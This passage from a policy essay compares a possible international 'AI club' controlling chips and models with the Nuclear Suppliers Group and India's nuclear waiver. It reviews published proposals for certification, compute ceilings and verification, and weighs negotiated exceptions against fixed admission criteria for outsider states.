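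Suppliers can also cut off access to a hosted model at once. When the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, India had time to find another supplier, whereas the cut-off of June 2026 took effect on the day of the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States used such a blunt measure because it has no trusted, standard process for judging a model's risks. If a model's weights are open, its maker cannot take it back once someone has downloaded it. A club would therefore have more power over hosted models than the NSG has over nuclear exports, but very little over downloaded models.

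Chips are easier to control than nuclear or missile goods. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. In the cartel model, *n* sellers keep to an agreement only if each values a dollar received next year at no less than 1 − 1/*n* dollars today. The minimum is about 67 cents with three sellers and 98 cents with 59. An agreement to withhold chips should therefore be easier to keep than the nuclear one, provided that no new producer appears.

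Inspection is less developed for AI than for nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons for AI from existing security agreements, including the IAEA's, and stressed the need for robust verification. India could list 14 reactors, and inspectors could account for the fuel in them. The same chips in a data centre can run a hospital's model in the morning and a weapons laboratory's at night, so accounting for the chips would not by itself show how they were used.

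Researchers have suggested ways to verify a state's behavior. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. Belfield leaves physical inspections to a later phase. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can constrain the development of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Until such methods are used regularly, a state outside a club cannot prove that it is behaving well, so members will probably judge it by its alliances.

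AI also changes much faster than reactors do. India's bargain took about 38 months, from the joint statement of July 2005 to the waiver. If closed models kept doubling the length of their tasks every 5.5 months, then over a negotiation of that length it would grow by a factor of

2^(38/5.5) ≈ 120.

Trends like this may not last, but even a much slower one would leave the parties with an agreement about obsolete models. They would need to negotiate about something more durable, such as access to whichever model is best at the time.

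Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The NSG's founders were meeting within about a year of India's 1974 nuclear test, and they did not invite the buyers. Governments that want a say in an AI club may have to establish their claim before it forms.

### Published proposals

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it adopted the international standards in its own law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and models to those countries. The proposal is based on civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines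 from American airports if the country falls short of international safety standards.

Most sanctions depend on someone being willing to impose them, a weakness the proposal is meant to fix. To be certified, states would have to write the trade bans into their own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to be lenient toward an uncertified country would have to change its law.

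Several features would help outsiders. National regulators would do most of the checking, so a country would not have to show its companies' secrets to foreigners. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor their firms. The most advanced AI states would have reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA, but other states would also have a voice. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group might start the scheme and expand it later.

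That last suggestion could repeat the history of the NSG, in which seven governments wrote the rules and later members had to accept them. A certified country might also still be denied chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for exports but probably not sufficient, because governments already consider other factors when they restrict AI hardware. Full-scope safeguards are likewise necessary but not sufficient for reactor exports.

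Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement proposes a similar exchange, in which a country could import advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the draft treaty on the book's website, would let parties sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres, although the article raises the possibility of banning that too.

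*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the closest thing to an AI club in the sense used here. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while preserving access to today's safe applications. Its members would track AI chips to check compliance. Outside states would keep useful AI tools, but they would find it harder to play the United States and China against each other because the two would be leading the coalition together.

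Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a narrower coalition of democracies that would share chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that this is a closed group that leaves universal participation as a distant hope, although the risks cross its borders. The NSG's history partly supports both views. A small group can agree on rules quickly, but it has to deal with sellers outside it, as the NSG did with China before 2004.

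In *India's AI Gambit*, an essay from mid-2025, the Indian analyst Sundeep Waslekar proposes the opposite of a club, an "inverse" NPT that would give no country special rights. Every country would accept the same limit of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations for training a model, initially for ten years with reviews every five. India would lead a core group with Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and a neutral international laboratory would do advanced research for all.

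The common ceiling would address India's old complaint that the NPT was unequal. But it would hardly restrict India, because it is 100,000 times what India's own language models had used. Nearly all the burden would fall on American and Chinese companies. Waslekar thinks both countries' governments may be more receptive than people expect, because they do not want a few corporations to become too powerful.

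A ten-year ceiling also relies on a guess about how fast AI will grow. Belfield projects that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 20 times Waslekar's limit. The rule would then restrict the leading developers within about five years, which may be the intention. If better methods let companies do more with less computing power, the rule could allow dangerous models while still forbidding some harmless ones.

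### Exceptions or criteria

One argument against negotiated exceptions is their effect on other states. India's waiver gave Pakistan no conditions to meet, and China went on to supply Pakistan without asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group. What a state offers in return for an exception may also have little to do with the danger. Ukraine gave up a reactor turbine sale to gain support for joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, and India's votes on Iran counted in Congress. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that the United States took 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China in exchange for export licences. A supplier that sells permission in this way starts to look like a cartel in the economist's sense.

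Exceptions are also hard to rely on when making long-term plans. Ahmad, writing in a Pakistani newspaper, complains that a country cannot build a university or a health system on rules that a single memo can rewrite. India had some protection because 45 governments had adopted its waiver together as a public text. A private understanding with one commerce secretary would give a state much less protection.

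Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. The NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states is clear, but it permanently excludes India from that status. A state can meet clear criteria and still defeat their purpose, as Iraq did when it ran a secret weapons programme as an NPT member with safeguards. Members can also write criteria to suit a state they favour. The nine commitments proposed in 2016, for example, nearly fitted India.

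AI criteria would also go out of date quickly. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, requiring a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and said the figure would need adjusting. A year later Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. By that standard, a country that had written the first figure into law would have set its threshold a hundred times too low.

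Whether an outsider state is better served by an exception or by published criteria depends on whether it has a powerful sponsor. India had one, and did better from an exception than it would have from any criteria the NSG was likely to adopt. Namibia has no such sponsor, so published criteria would be worth more to it, but only if meeting them led to admission. It already belongs to the NPT and follows the NSG's guidelines, and it is still waiting. An AI club could avoid this by setting criteria that expire after a year or so and admitting any state that meets them unless a member objects publicly and gives its reasons. A determined member could still object, but it could no longer disguise its objection as a request for more discussion.
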